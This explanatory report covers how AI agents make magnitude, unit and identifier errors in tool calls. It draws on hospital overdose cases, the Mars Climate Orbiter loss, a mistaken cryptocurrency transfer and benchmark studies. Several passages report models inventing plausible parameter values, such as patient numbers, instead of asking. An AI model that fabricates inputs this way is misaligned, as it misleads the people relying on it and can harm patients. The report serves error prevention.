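# Preventing magnitude, unit and identifier errors by AI agents in high-stakes systems

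## What these errors are and how an agent's action can contain them

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, often over many steps. It can order a drug through a hospital's electronic health record (the system that holds patient data and receives orders), move money through a payment service, or set the rate of a connected pump or the temperature of a connected furnace. In each case, it fills in fields with a name or code, a number and a unit. These entries can be correctly formatted and still contain a dose ten times too high, a number in the wrong unit, or another patient's record number.

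Doctors, nurses and pharmacists made these errors long before software did. Hospitals have built up safeguards designed around human eyes, hands and attention, such as barcode scanning, dose limits, second signatures and special ways of printing drug names. Whether these still work when a model fills in the fields depends a good deal on how the error arises.

In a magnitude error, the unit is correct but the number is wrong by a large factor, typically a power of ten. In a unit error, the agent writes or reads a number in a different unit from the one the writer meant. In an identifier error, the agent acts on the wrong patient, drug, account or device because it confused one name or code with another or invented one.

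Magnitude and unit errors change different parts of the intended quantity n × u, where n is a number and u is a unit. A magnitude error typically replaces n with n × 10^k, where k is a nonzero integer. A unit error replaces u with another unit u′, which multiplies the quantity by u′/u. This factor is 1,000 when milligrams (mg) replace micrograms (mcg), and about 2.2 when someone reads a weight in pounds as kilograms.

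### From a request to an executed order

Suppose a doctor asks an agent to start Maria Keller on levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, at 1.6 micrograms (mcg) per kilogram once a day. (The patient and numbers are fictional.) The agent searches the health record, finds Keller under number 4471902 with a weight of 62.5 kg, and multiplies 1.6 by 62.5 to get 100 mcg. Then it writes a tool call.

A tool call is a structured request from an agent to a program, with named fields such as dose, unit and patient number. The model only writes the request. The application around it runs the program and returns the result to the model, as OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes.

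A tool's schema is a machine-readable description of its fields and the values each accepts. Here, the schema might require the dose to be a positive number and the unit to be mcg, mg, g or mL. Software can check a call against the schema before the tool runs.

The model reads and writes all text, including the call, in chunks called text tokens. A text token may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) notes that Google's Gemma models split numbers into single digits, so 100 and 1000 differ by one text token in these models.

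Here is the correct call beside three faulty ones:

| Field | Correct | Dose times ten | mg for mcg | Another patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 4471902 | 4471902 | 4471902 | 4471920 |
| Drug | levothyroxine | levothyroxine | levothyroxine | levothyroxine |
| Dose | 100 | 1000 | 100 | 100 |
| Unit | mcg | mcg | mg | mcg |
| Frequency | once daily | once daily | once daily | once daily |

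The same faulty call can have different causes. In the case of the tenfold dose, the agent may have misread the weight as 625 instead of 62.5 and then correctly multiplied it by 1.6 to get 1,000. It may also have read the weight correctly but multiplied wrong, or calculated the correct dose of 100 and then entered an extra zero in the dose field.

Unit errors can enter just as early and may then leave no trace in the unit field. If the record gives Keller's weight as 138 pounds and the agent reads this as kilograms, the dose comes out at about 221 mcg. The unit is right, the number looks like a plausible dose, and pounds appear nowhere in the call. The agent may also get the patient number wrong, either by taking the wrong row when the search returns two Kellers or by swapping the last two digits when copying from the right row. It could also order the wrong drug, such as liothyronine, a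 different thyroid hormone with a similar name.

### Values a system can reject, and values it cannot

Software rejects some wrong values before they can affect a patient. If an agent ordering a drug writes "one hundred" where the schema requires a number, the software refuses the call. A record number that has the right length but belongs to nobody passes the schema, then fails when the system looks it up. In both cases, the agent gets an error message and can try again.

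All three faulty calls in the table would pass schema validation, as long as the schema sets no upper limit on the dose and 4471920 belongs to a real patient. A pharmacist would object to 100 mg of levothyroxine, which is a thousand times the intended dose, and a programmer could write a rule to catch it. The call with the other patient's number is harder to catch, because only a comparison with the doctor's request reveals the error.

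Developers can now prevent most malformed calls with constrained decoding, which OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes. After each token, software determines which tokens the schema permits next and sets the probability of all others to zero. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, an older GPT-4 model scored below 40% and a specially trained version of GPT-4o scored 93%, which constrained decoding raised to 100%. But the method only enforces the form of a call. Once the model has written 100 in the dose field, the schema permits another zero as well as the comma that ends the number, and OpenAI warns that the model may still make mistakes within the values.

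Tighter schemas prevent only some of these errors. OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, includes an example schema for a temperature reading that restricts the unit to F or C and the value to between −130 and 130. A reading of 25 °C that the model records as 25 °F still satisfies this schema. Schemas can also cause errors, because every field is compulsory in Structured Outputs mode and OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema, which can lead it to invent content when the input is unrelated to the fields. If the schema has a patient-number field and the request contains no number, the model may well make one up unless the developer has allowed an empty value.

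Studies that classify agent failures repeatedly separate calls with the wrong format or type from valid calls that contain a wrong value. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools through a common connection standard, calls the second kind "semantic parameter errors" and gives swapped identities as its leading example. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, based on 1,268 posts and code snippets about bugs in agent software, so the errors it covers are largely those of human programmers. One of its examples is a magnitude error, a learning rate of 10 instead of 0.01, which is a thousand times too large. In the office tasks of *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), an agent told to assign a case to a named colleague might pass a different user or an invented ID, and the paper stresses that such a call may still succeed. *Safeguarding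 LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives a financial example, in which an agent uses the right tool to transfer money but enters details that do not match the user's request.

A tool that rejects a value returns an error message, but one that accepts a wrong value returns an ordinary result. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested what agents do after receiving such a result. The agents worked on tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, once normally and once with software that intercepted their first tool call. The software replaced one argument with a wrong value that the schema accepts, such as another patient's identifier, a related drug, or Manchester instead of London. The agent then received the result of the altered call.

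Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the disturbed run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The swap turned 286 tasks from right to wrong, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 152 of those 157, the agent had written the correct value itself, so it received data about a different patient or city from the one it had requested and continued with the task. The errors were also hard to detect from the final answers. A panel of three language models judged the same answers against a description of the task and estimated a rise of 2.5 percentage points.

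The seven models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. All of them are small or superseded, and Gurram did not run the paired comparison on any stronger model. The setup also withheld the tools' schemas from the models. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed almost no effect, but only because their calls seldom executed. A current model might notice the mismatch more often, but it would still have to do so unprompted.

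### Slips and mistakes

Safety researchers sort human errors by what the person was trying to do. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason defines a slip as an action that does not go as planned, and a mistake as an action that goes as planned but follows a wrong plan. His medical example of a slip is a magnitude error, in which a physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake. *What do family physicians consider an error?* recounts that the US Institute of Medicine kept this division but called the two types errors of execution and errors of planning. Reason considers mistakes much harder to detect because it is not always obvious what the right plan would have been. Darby (2014) quotes that passage in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's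 2013 book *A Life in Error*.

A model has no intention that anyone can inspect directly, but many models write out their reasoning before they act, which is the nearest thing. One could call an error a slip if the reasoning arrives at 100 mcg and the call contains 1000, and a mistake if the reasoning already contains the wrong dose. This does not fully match Reason's scheme, which counts a misread signal as a slip. If a model misread a weight, the error would appear in its reasoning and the call would agree with it, so the error would be classed here as a mistake.

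Measured this way, mistakes seem to be much the more common of the two. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play simulated poker, where software can compute a reference action for each decision. The agents' moves contradicted the decisions they had just stated in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most errors arose before the agent stated its decision. Of 653 wrong decisions by Haiku that Wang could break down, 38% involved a bad estimate of the hand and 33% contradicted the rule Haiku had just restated; the rest were borderline. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and repeated a rule that meant raising on anything above about 22%, but then only called. Only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors contradicted a rule it had just restated, so the mix varies with the model.

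These rates do not apply to hospitals, because a poker move is one of four words, while a medication order has half a dozen fields, including a seven-digit number that the agent must copy exactly. Wang did not test larger models.

Written reasoning matters most when something changes during a task. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had to move files. The prompt gave a file's lock state and then a notice that it had flipped. When the agent acted without reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 17 test pairs and the unlocked one in 4. When it reasoned first, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. Change is "a powerful error producer" in people as well, according to Reason, who describes a bus driver in Wales who took a double-decker under a low bridge on a route normally driven with a single-decker. An agent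 could make the same kind of error with a dose that the doctor revises halfway down the record.

There is also evidence that some errors are closer to true slips. Sun and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read Gemma 2 2B's internal activations as it added three-digit numbers. The probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum over 90% of the time, on a set of problems half of which the model got wrong. They found the same in Phi-3, another small model, but caution that the probes may be refining partial, noisy information about the sum, so the model may not have "known" the answer. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar gap in decisions about whether to call a tool, where models often acted against a correct internal signal. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025),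 models failed to carry out a long, simple task even when given the plan and all the knowledge they needed. They made more errors once their own earlier errors were in the context, though thinking before answering reduced this effect.

So the distinction fits a model loosely, and it is mainly useful for showing where a check can work. Software that compares the agent's reasoning with its call can catch the extra zero. If the agent misread the weight, its reasoning and call agree, so the software has to compare the call with the record or the doctor's request.

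One part of Reason's account applies more easily to language models. Reason argues that when a mental process lacks some of what it needs, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent and familiar in that setting. Language models, which learn by predicting likely text, do something comparable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that they tend to fill in a missing parameter with a plausible value rather than ask for it. A plausible value is also the most likely to pass the schema check.

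### Irreversibility and speed

The harm an error does has little to do with the size of the blunder. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, as Reason points out, but a slip of the same kind at a control panel was one of the necessary causes of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. Much depends on whether anyone can undo the action in time. A pharmacist can cancel an order still waiting in a queue, but nobody can take back a drug that a pump has already infused, and a bank cannot always recover a transfer.

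An agent's speed leaves less time to undo an error. Hours often pass between a doctor's order and the first dose, and several people might check the order in that time. An agent can go from request to executed call in seconds, and if the next step is also automatic, there is no pause unless someone has built one in.

Several agents can also make the same error. Copies of one model share the same weights and often the same instructions, so a record layout that leads one copy to read pounds as kilograms may lead all of them to do it, whereas a doctor who misplaces a decimal point usually does so alone. Suppose a hospital's agents place 200 orders an hour, the layout causes an error in one order in twenty, and nobody notices for three hours. By then, the agents will have placed 30 valid but wrong orders.

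## Magnitude errors: misplaced decimals and powers of ten

### Tenfold errors in hospitals

An extra zero or a lost decimal point changes a number tenfold, and the result still looks like an ordinary number. On paper, a nurse may overlook a faint decimal point, or read the U in 10U as a zero and give 100 units instead of 10. *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2012) gives the example of "propranolol10mg", where the missing space makes the final l look like a 1, so that 10 mg is read as 110 mg. At an infusion pump, someone may press a key twice and enter 88 instead of 8, or press the decimal point without it registering. On many pumps, the zero, decimal point and enter keys are also close together. Rules against trailing zeros keep people from reading 5.0 mg as 50 mg, but they only help with written errors.

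Software faults can have the same effect. After a Windows upgrade in 2021, the computer system at several Australian hospitals began to repeat the last digit of doses, so that 17 mg became 177 mg, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *More 10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2021).

Children are especially at risk because most of their doses involve a calculation. A doctor multiplies a dose per kilogram by the child's weight, and a nurse then converts the milligrams into millilitres, sometimes adjusting for the concentration the pharmacy has in stock. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes* (2021), the clinical pharmacologist Daniel Hawcutt explains that staff cannot develop a feel for the right dose because doses vary so much. The same hospital may treat a 5 kg baby and a 50 kg teenager, so ten times the baby's dose may be right for the teenager. Software that checks only whether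 a dose is normal for the drug will miss a tenfold overdose in the baby.

Doherty and McDonnell (2012), in *Tenfold medication errors*, reviewed five years of incident reports at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Of 6,643 reports about medication, 252 described a tenfold error, or about one for every 1,600 patient-days. Morphine was the drug most often involved, and opioids were the most common class, followed by antimicrobials and anticoagulants. Staff or families caught 123 of the errors before they reached the child, and 22 reports described harm. Almost 30% of the errors were underdoses, especially of antimicrobials, which can leave an infection untreated.

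Miscalculated doses and wrongly programmed pumps were the main sources of error. Paper orders often contributed, but Patient Safety Solutions points out that almost as many errors got past the electronic ordering system. More than a third of the errors happened when a nurse gave the drug, too late for a pharmacist or the ordering system to stop them.

*Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales* (Tse and Tuthill, 2020) draws on two years of monthly reports from paediatricians and hospital pharmacists. It counts 50 doses that were at least ten times too high or too low, or 4.6 a year per 100,000 children. Twenty of these reached the child. Five children were harmed, one of whom needed intensive care, and all recovered. The 50 errors involved 37 different drugs, so a watch list of a few dangerous drugs would have missed most of the errors.

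Both studies probably undercount errors, because staff can only report the ones they notice. In another study, described in The Pharmaceutical Journal, researchers filmed doctors and nurses treating simulated emergencies in children. Afterwards, the clinicians identified only 2 of their 52 medication errors.

A tenfold error can also happen when the calculation is right. In March 2020, Felicity, a four-year-old girl with a serious heart condition, needed the blood thinner dalteparin at 100 units per kilogram. She weighed 15.2 kg, so the doctor calculated a dose of 1,520 units and rounded it down to 1,500. The doctor then selected a prefilled syringe of 15,000 units in the hospital's prescribing software, meaning to change the dose to 1,500 units, but never changed it. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), reconstructs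 what followed.

A pharmacist thought the dose looked high and checked the reference book, but noticed the 15 and missed the extra zero. Several nurses also questioned the dose, but were reassured when they found that the pharmacy had approved it and that the doctor had typed "as per discussion with haematology" in a comment box. Felicity received five injections over a weekend before a nurse noticed that the box held an adult dose that the ward did not normally stock, and recalculated. A scan found new bleeding in Felicity's brain, and HSIB concluded that the overdose had contributed to it. Her family told the investigators that she has not been able to walk or speak since.

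An agent would avoid some human errors because it usually receives typed text instead of handwriting and has no keys to press twice. But it still has to calculate the dose correctly, and it could easily repeat the doctor's slip if the ordering software fills in a standard dose that someone has to overwrite. The resulting order would be valid, and a comment saying that haematology had agreed to the treatment would be true.

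### Numbers as text tokens

A calculator stores 1,500 as a quantity, but a language model receives it as one or more text tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. It then has to infer the size of 1,500 from the digits and their order.

Gemma splits numbers into single digits, but not every model does. A model that groups digits in threes from the left would split 1500 into 150 and 0, and 15000 into 150 and 00. Felicity's correct dose and her overdose would then have the same first token and differ only in the second.

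*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) cites Singh and Strouse's finding that a model's arithmetic accuracy depends on how it groups digits. McLeish and colleagues improved a model's arithmetic by giving it extra information about each digit's position.

The same quantity can also be written as quite different text tokens. For example, 0.75 L, 3/4 L and 750 mL are equal, but nothing in the tokens shows this. The model has to have learned the conversions in training and apply them correctly each time. Records and requests often mix such forms, as when a doctor writes 0.5 mg and the pharmacy's label gives 500 mcg.

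### The same problem in different notations

Atta-Duncan tested whether models give the same answer when only the notation changes. The test had 3,600 short word problems about volumes, lengths and speeds, each with an exact answer. Software wrote every problem in a standard form and rewrote many of them in other forms, for a total of 8,600 prompts. There were 1,000 rewrites of each of five kinds:

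- a decimal as a fraction (0.5 as 1/2)
- a large number in scientific notation (8230 as 8.23 × 10³)
- a decimal as a percentage (0.25 as 25%)
- a digit as a word (12 as twelve)
- a quantity in a smaller unit (2 m as 200 cm), with the answer still due in the original unit.

Atta-Duncan ran five compressed open-weight models: Qwen3.5-4B, two versions of Qwen3.5-9B compressed to different degrees, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4.

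Most of the models' apparent failures on scientific notation came from the parser, the program that read their answers. The prompt asked for a final line with a number and a unit. The parser accepted 14940 and 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 x 10^4, although the prompt had not ruled this form out. Scores on these problems ranged from 0.5% to 34.7%. After Atta-Duncan converted the rejected notation into one the parser could read and rescored the answers, the range rose to between 88.6% and 99.6%, and Mistral moved from the lowest score to the highest.

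Across the five systems, 4,017 of the 4,260 apparent failures on scientific notation were correct answers. Most of the others came from Qwen models that reached a length limit before finishing.

An agent could run into the same problem with a tool. If the tool rejected the number, it would do little harm, since the agent could write the number differently. A more lenient tool could do more damage by reading the 1.494 and ignoring the power of ten, which would make a correct answer ten thousand times too small.

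After the correction, these were the percentages of right answers:

| System | Standard form | Scientific notation | Smaller unit | Fraction | Percentage | Number word | Right in every form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, more compressed | 99.5 | 90.2 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 97.7 | 100 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, less compressed | 99.5 | 88.6 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 93.5 |
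| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 100 | 98.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 99.6 | 69.9 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 99.7 | 84.8 |

The columns cover different sets of problems, so not every low score reflects the notation. Mistral, for example, got 91.4% of the percentage problems right and 91.6% of the same problems in standard form. Fractions did lower the scores of Mistral and the Qwen models, by between 6 and 9 points.

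The largest drop was Mistral's, from 98.0% on problems in standard form to 69.9% on problems with a smaller unit. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. In one problem, Mistral had to give the total length in meters of 11 boards, each 330 centimeters long. It correctly worked out 3630 centimeters but gave its answer as 3630 meters instead of 36.3.

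This is strictly a unit error, because 3630 is correct in centimeters. But metric units differ by powers of ten, so anyone who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the model skipped a conversion or misplaced a decimal point. The other errors fit the same explanation, though Atta-Duncan cautions that we cannot tell from the answers what happened inside the model.

Of these 265 errors, 253 came from problems involving either repeated lengths, such as the boards, or fractions of a container's capacity. Mistral got 98% of problems right when it had to add two volumes, even with the smaller unit, so a developer who had tried it only on a few additions would have missed this weakness.

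Mistral also wrote very little. Its median answer to the problems with a smaller unit was 11 text tokens long. The Qwen models wrote between 168 and 205, although Atta-Duncan had switched off the reasoning mode in both families, and they got over 99% right. Mistral might have done better if it had written out the conversion, but the experiment did not test this.

It also tested no frontier models, and the problems were short, artificial and involved no tools. Mistral's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a current hospital agent would get a dose wrong.

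The models gave the same wrong answer to every version of a problem in at most 0.3% of cases, so asking a question in several notations and comparing the answers might catch errors. Atta-Duncan tried this on 120 of the problems. With three notations, the answers disagreed in 122 of 1,200 cases, and only one disagreement exposed a real error. With three phrasings that left the numbers unchanged, there were 15 disagreements. The models made too few errors on these problems for the test to show which method is better at finding them, but hospital staff would soon learn to ignore warnings if they saw 121 false alarms for every real error.

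### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger on X a few hundred dollars' worth of cryptocurrency but instead sent its entire holding of the coin, worth more than a thousand times as much. Nik Pash, an OpenAI engineer, had built the agent on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, and had given it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Strangers then created a coin in the agent's name, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent about 5% of the supply. When an X user asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent sent 52,439,283 LOBSTAR, according to ChainCatcher.

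The coins were worth $441,788 at the market price, but the recipient sold them all about fifteen minutes later for roughly $40,000 (HodlFM, 2026). Market value is the latest price times the number of coins, and there were too few buyers to take 5% of the supply at that price. The price rose after the sale, and SolanaFloor valued the same number of coins at almost $550,000.

An X user called Branch suggested that the agent had confused two decimal settings. Blockchain software avoids fractions by storing each amount as a whole number, N = a × 10^d, where a is the amount and d is the coin's number of decimals. SOL has nine decimals, so the software stores 30 SOL as 30,000,000,000. Coins from the Solana launch site pump.fun have six, according to *PumpFun Mechanics*, agiprolabs' guide for trading agents. Cyberscope, a service that scans crypto coins, also lists six decimals for a coin named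 Lobstar, though that coin could be one of several imitations.

If a program encodes an amount with d₁ decimals and the blockchain reads it with d₂, the amount is multiplied by 10^(d₁ − d₂). Suppose an agent means to send 52,439 coins and encodes the amount with nine decimals, as 52,439,000,000,000. A blockchain that uses six decimals would transfer 52,439,000 coins, a thousand times too many.

Branch thought the nine decimals came from USDC, a coin tied to the dollar. But USDC has six decimals on Solana, so a mix-up with SOL would be more likely, especially as the stranger had asked for SOL. The amounts also roughly fit, since 52,439 LOBSTAR were worth about $440 at the market price and Branch valued 4 SOL at $366.

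However, the agent sent every LOBSTAR coin it had. If it had multiplied the intended amount by a thousand, the result would have matched the whole balance only by coincidence.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traces the emptied wallet to a tool call the agent produced with a name longer than the 200 characters that the model provider allowed. The provider then rejected every further request in that session, because each one included the faulty call. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to a file before it condenses a long conversation, but the session failed before this could happen, and Pash had to start a new session.

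The agent still had its personality and tool files, and it read transcripts of its old conversations to catch up. From these it picked up its habit of buying LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money. But it had never written down that it already owned millions of coins. After buying about $300 worth for the man with the sick uncle, it checked its balance, saw 52 million coins, mistook them for the coins it had just bought, and sent them all.

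Pash does not name the language model behind the agent, and the account is a developer's explanation of a failure in their own system. But it fits the emptied wallet much better than Branch's theory does, and Pash had access to the agent's files and conversations. The account also implies that a check on the form of a tool call, which should have been harmless, set off the events that led to the loss.

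The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the agent mixed up decimals, the transfer tool should accept amounts as a person would write them, look up the coin's decimal setting and do the conversion in code. If Pash's explanation is correct, this would have made no difference, because the agent requested 52 million coins and the tool correctly sent them.

Telling the agent to check its balance would not have been enough either, because it did check and misunderstood what it saw. It needed a receipt for the number of coins it had bought, or the balance from before the purchase to subtract from the new one. A lasting record of what it owned and where the coins came from would also have helped after the restart. A cap on the value of a single transfer could have stopped the payment under either explanation.

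## Unit errors: a plausible number in the wrong unit

### The Septra overdose

In 2013, a nurse at the University of California, San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The doctor had typed the right number, 160, but the ordering screen attached the wrong unit to it. Robert Wachter, a physician there, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* and in *The Overdose* (2015), a series of excerpts from it.

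The boy, Pablo Garcia, had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, and he regularly took an antibiotic called Septra to prevent them. When he came in for a colonoscopy, a resident named Jenny Lucca ordered Septra at 5 mg per kilogram. Hospital policy required weight-based orders for children under 40 kg. Garcia weighed 38.6 kg, so the software calculated a dose of 193 mg.

The tablets came in 160 mg, 17% less than the calculated dose. A second policy barred the pharmacist, Benjamin Chan, from approving an order if the tablet differed from the calculated dose by more than 5%. The blog Isegoria, which reprints long passages from the book, gives the text message Chan sent to Lucca: "Dose rounded by >5%. Correct dose 160 mg. Pls reorder."

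Lucca reopened the order, typed 160 into the dose box and clicked "Accept". But UCSF had configured the screen to start in mg/kg for any child under 40 kg, so the software multiplied again:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets.

*Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, physician Patricia Salber's review of the book, describes a different default, in which the screen kept whichever unit the doctor had used last. Either default would have caused the overdose, because Lucca's first order was in mg/kg.

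The order passed every later check. The software showed Lucca a warning about the overdose. Wachter, quoted in EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, explained that Lucca had a long list of tasks, took the warning for another of the many with no clinical importance, and dismissed it. Lucca's colleagues had advised doing that, according to *Alert Fatigue*, a page on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site.

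O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, an online chapter of Wachter's book, explains that no order at UCSF goes straight from the doctor's signature to the nurse. The order therefore went back to Chan, who now saw the number from the text message on an order a doctor had signed. In a talk reported in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015), Wachter said that the staff saw what they expected to see. They checked the number, which was right, and missed the unit.

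Next, a robot packed exactly what the order called for, sealing the tablets in barcoded packages and binding these onto half a dozen rings. A pharmacist or technician counting out 38½ tablets for one dose would almost certainly have stopped, as the writer Nicholas Carr points out on the blog Rough Type. Chan told Wachter that the hospital had dropped the pharmacist's check on the robot's work because the machine was so accurate.

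The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had doubts. Levitt was covering an unfamiliar ward and had only given Septra as a liquid or through a vein. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), Levitt thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the barcode on the first tablet instead. The scan confirmed the dose, and Levitt wondered whether Garcia was part of a research program. Garcia was not surprised, because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, and he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

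The robot and the barcode scan could check only whether the tablets matched the order, and the tablets did match. The alert compared the order with a normal dose, but Lucca dismissed it. Chan, the pharmacist, and Levitt, the nurse, could have made the same comparison, but each had a signature or a scan that seemed to confirm the dose.

Chan's message gives the dose as 160 mg, so an agent that received it would have seen the unit. Whether the unit reached the order would depend on the tool. If the tool's schema required a unit, the agent would probably enter mg. But if the unit were optional and the tool defaulted to mg/kg for small patients, a call with just 160 in the dose field would order the same 38½ tablets. Wachter notes that an ordering screen could leave the unit blank and make the doctor choose every time, but few systems do this because of the extra clicks. Those clicks wouldn't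 be a problem if an agent filled in the form.

### How a number loses its unit

Lucca's 160 was wrong because Lucca had one unit in mind and the screen was set to another. Other unit errors happen in much the same way. A default, column heading or convention specifies the unit, and someone copies only the number to a place where a different default or convention applies.

Body weight is a common example in the United States, where people usually know their weight in pounds but doses are calculated per kilogram. If someone enters the pounds as kilograms, every weight-based dose comes out at 2.2 times the correct amount.

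PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* describes a 17-month-old whose recorded weight was 25 kg (55 pounds), which would be normal for a child of seven or eight. A toddler might well weigh 25 pounds, or about 11 kg. The clinician prescribed from the recorded weight, so the dose was about twice what it should have been. The child's mother noticed the wrong weight and called.

Without that call, the child's next prescription would have used the same wrong weight. The pharmacy had probably received that weight too, so a pharmacist who recalculated the dose would have got the same wrong answer. The commentary on the case suggests that the clinician might have noticed the problem if she had had to write out "25 kilograms" with the toddler in front of her. An agent can't see the child, but it can usually find a date of birth in the record and compare the weight with the child's age.

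NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a unit error in 1999. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to take momentum out of its flywheels, and software on the ground recorded how hard each firing had pushed it. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required these figures in newton-seconds, but the software wrote them in pound-seconds. The navigators assumed the figures followed the specification, so they underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45, the number of newtons in a pound of force.

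Each error was small, but there were 10 to 14 times as many firings as the navigators had expected, and the errors built up over nine months. The last course correction aimed to have the orbiter pass 226 km above Mars. Over the following week, the estimated altitude fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The true altitude was probably 57 km, too low for the spacecraft to survive.

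Engineers had noticed discrepancies in the spring and summer, but reported them only informally. Testing could also have caught the error before launch, but NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), a safety bulletin, says nobody had confirmed that the software met its requirements.

These are the three cases side by side:

| Case | Where the reader got the unit | Unit meant | Unit read | Effect |
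|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septra | Default on the ordering screen | mg | mg per kg | Dose 38.6 times too high |
| Toddler's weight | Weight field in the record | Probably pounds | Kilograms | Dose about twice too high |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Written specification for the file | Pound-seconds | Newton-seconds | Thrust underestimated 4.45 times |

Unlike the metric conversions in the previous section, none of these shifts the number by a power of ten, so someone looking for a misplaced decimal point would find nothing wrong. The smaller factors are also harder to notice. The 38-fold overdose set off an alert, but a dose 2.2 times too high, like the 221 mcg of levothyroxine in the Maria Keller example, may be normal for a heavier patient.

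Writing the unit down does not help if people can read it in two ways. In *Medication Overdose*, Kaushal (2003) discusses a 15-year-old boy who received about three times the intended dose of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug. The confusion was over "mg/kg/d", where "d" can mean day or dose. Kaushal also recalls a case where the total dose for a course of cyclophosphamide, a chemotherapy drug, became the daily dose.

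A missing unit can also make another error harder to see. In CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a patient's medication list showed the heart drug digoxin as 0.0625, with no unit. She later moved to a rehabilitation facility whose software did not accept milligrams. By then the dose had become 0.625 mg, ten times too high, and a doctor correctly converted it to 625 mcg.

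An agent copies numbers in this way all the time. It may read a weight from a table whose heading gives the unit, copy only the number into its notes, use it in a calculation several steps later and enter the result into a tool that expects a different unit. Some tools will have default units that the agent cannot see, much as Lucca overlooked the default on the screen.

### How models compare quantities

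To notice that a dose is too high, a model has to compare it with another quantity, which may be in a different unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) studies how models make such comparisons, using questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The questions cover metric and imperial lengths and weights, with numbers from 0.001 to just under 10,000.

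They measured how close each comparison was with a formula they call the quantity margin:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s(u₁) and s(u₂) are the sizes of their units relative to a base unit such as the meter. The logarithms are to base 10. The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive, and the second is larger if it is negative. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04, so 1.2 m is longer. The margin is close to zero because the two lengths are close.

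The models compared quantities well when the margin was large and much worse when it was near zero. This held for lengths and weights and for different wordings of the question. Comparisons between a metric and an imperial unit tended to be harder than those within one system, and even writing "meter" instead of "m" changed overall accuracy.

A person would probably convert 1.2 m to 120 cm and then compare it with 110 cm. The models seem to have relied more on two rough cues, the larger number and the larger unit. These cues conflict here because 110 cm has the larger number but the smaller unit. When conflicting cues nearly cancel out, a model that adds them up roughly can easily choose the wrong length.

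To test this explanation, Sasaki and colleagues used the probabilities a model gave to two answers to measure how strongly it preferred one to the other. They then tried to predict this preference from different kinds of information. The table shows how much of the variation in preference each kind explained, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The figures are for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In a close comparison, the larger length is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

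| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
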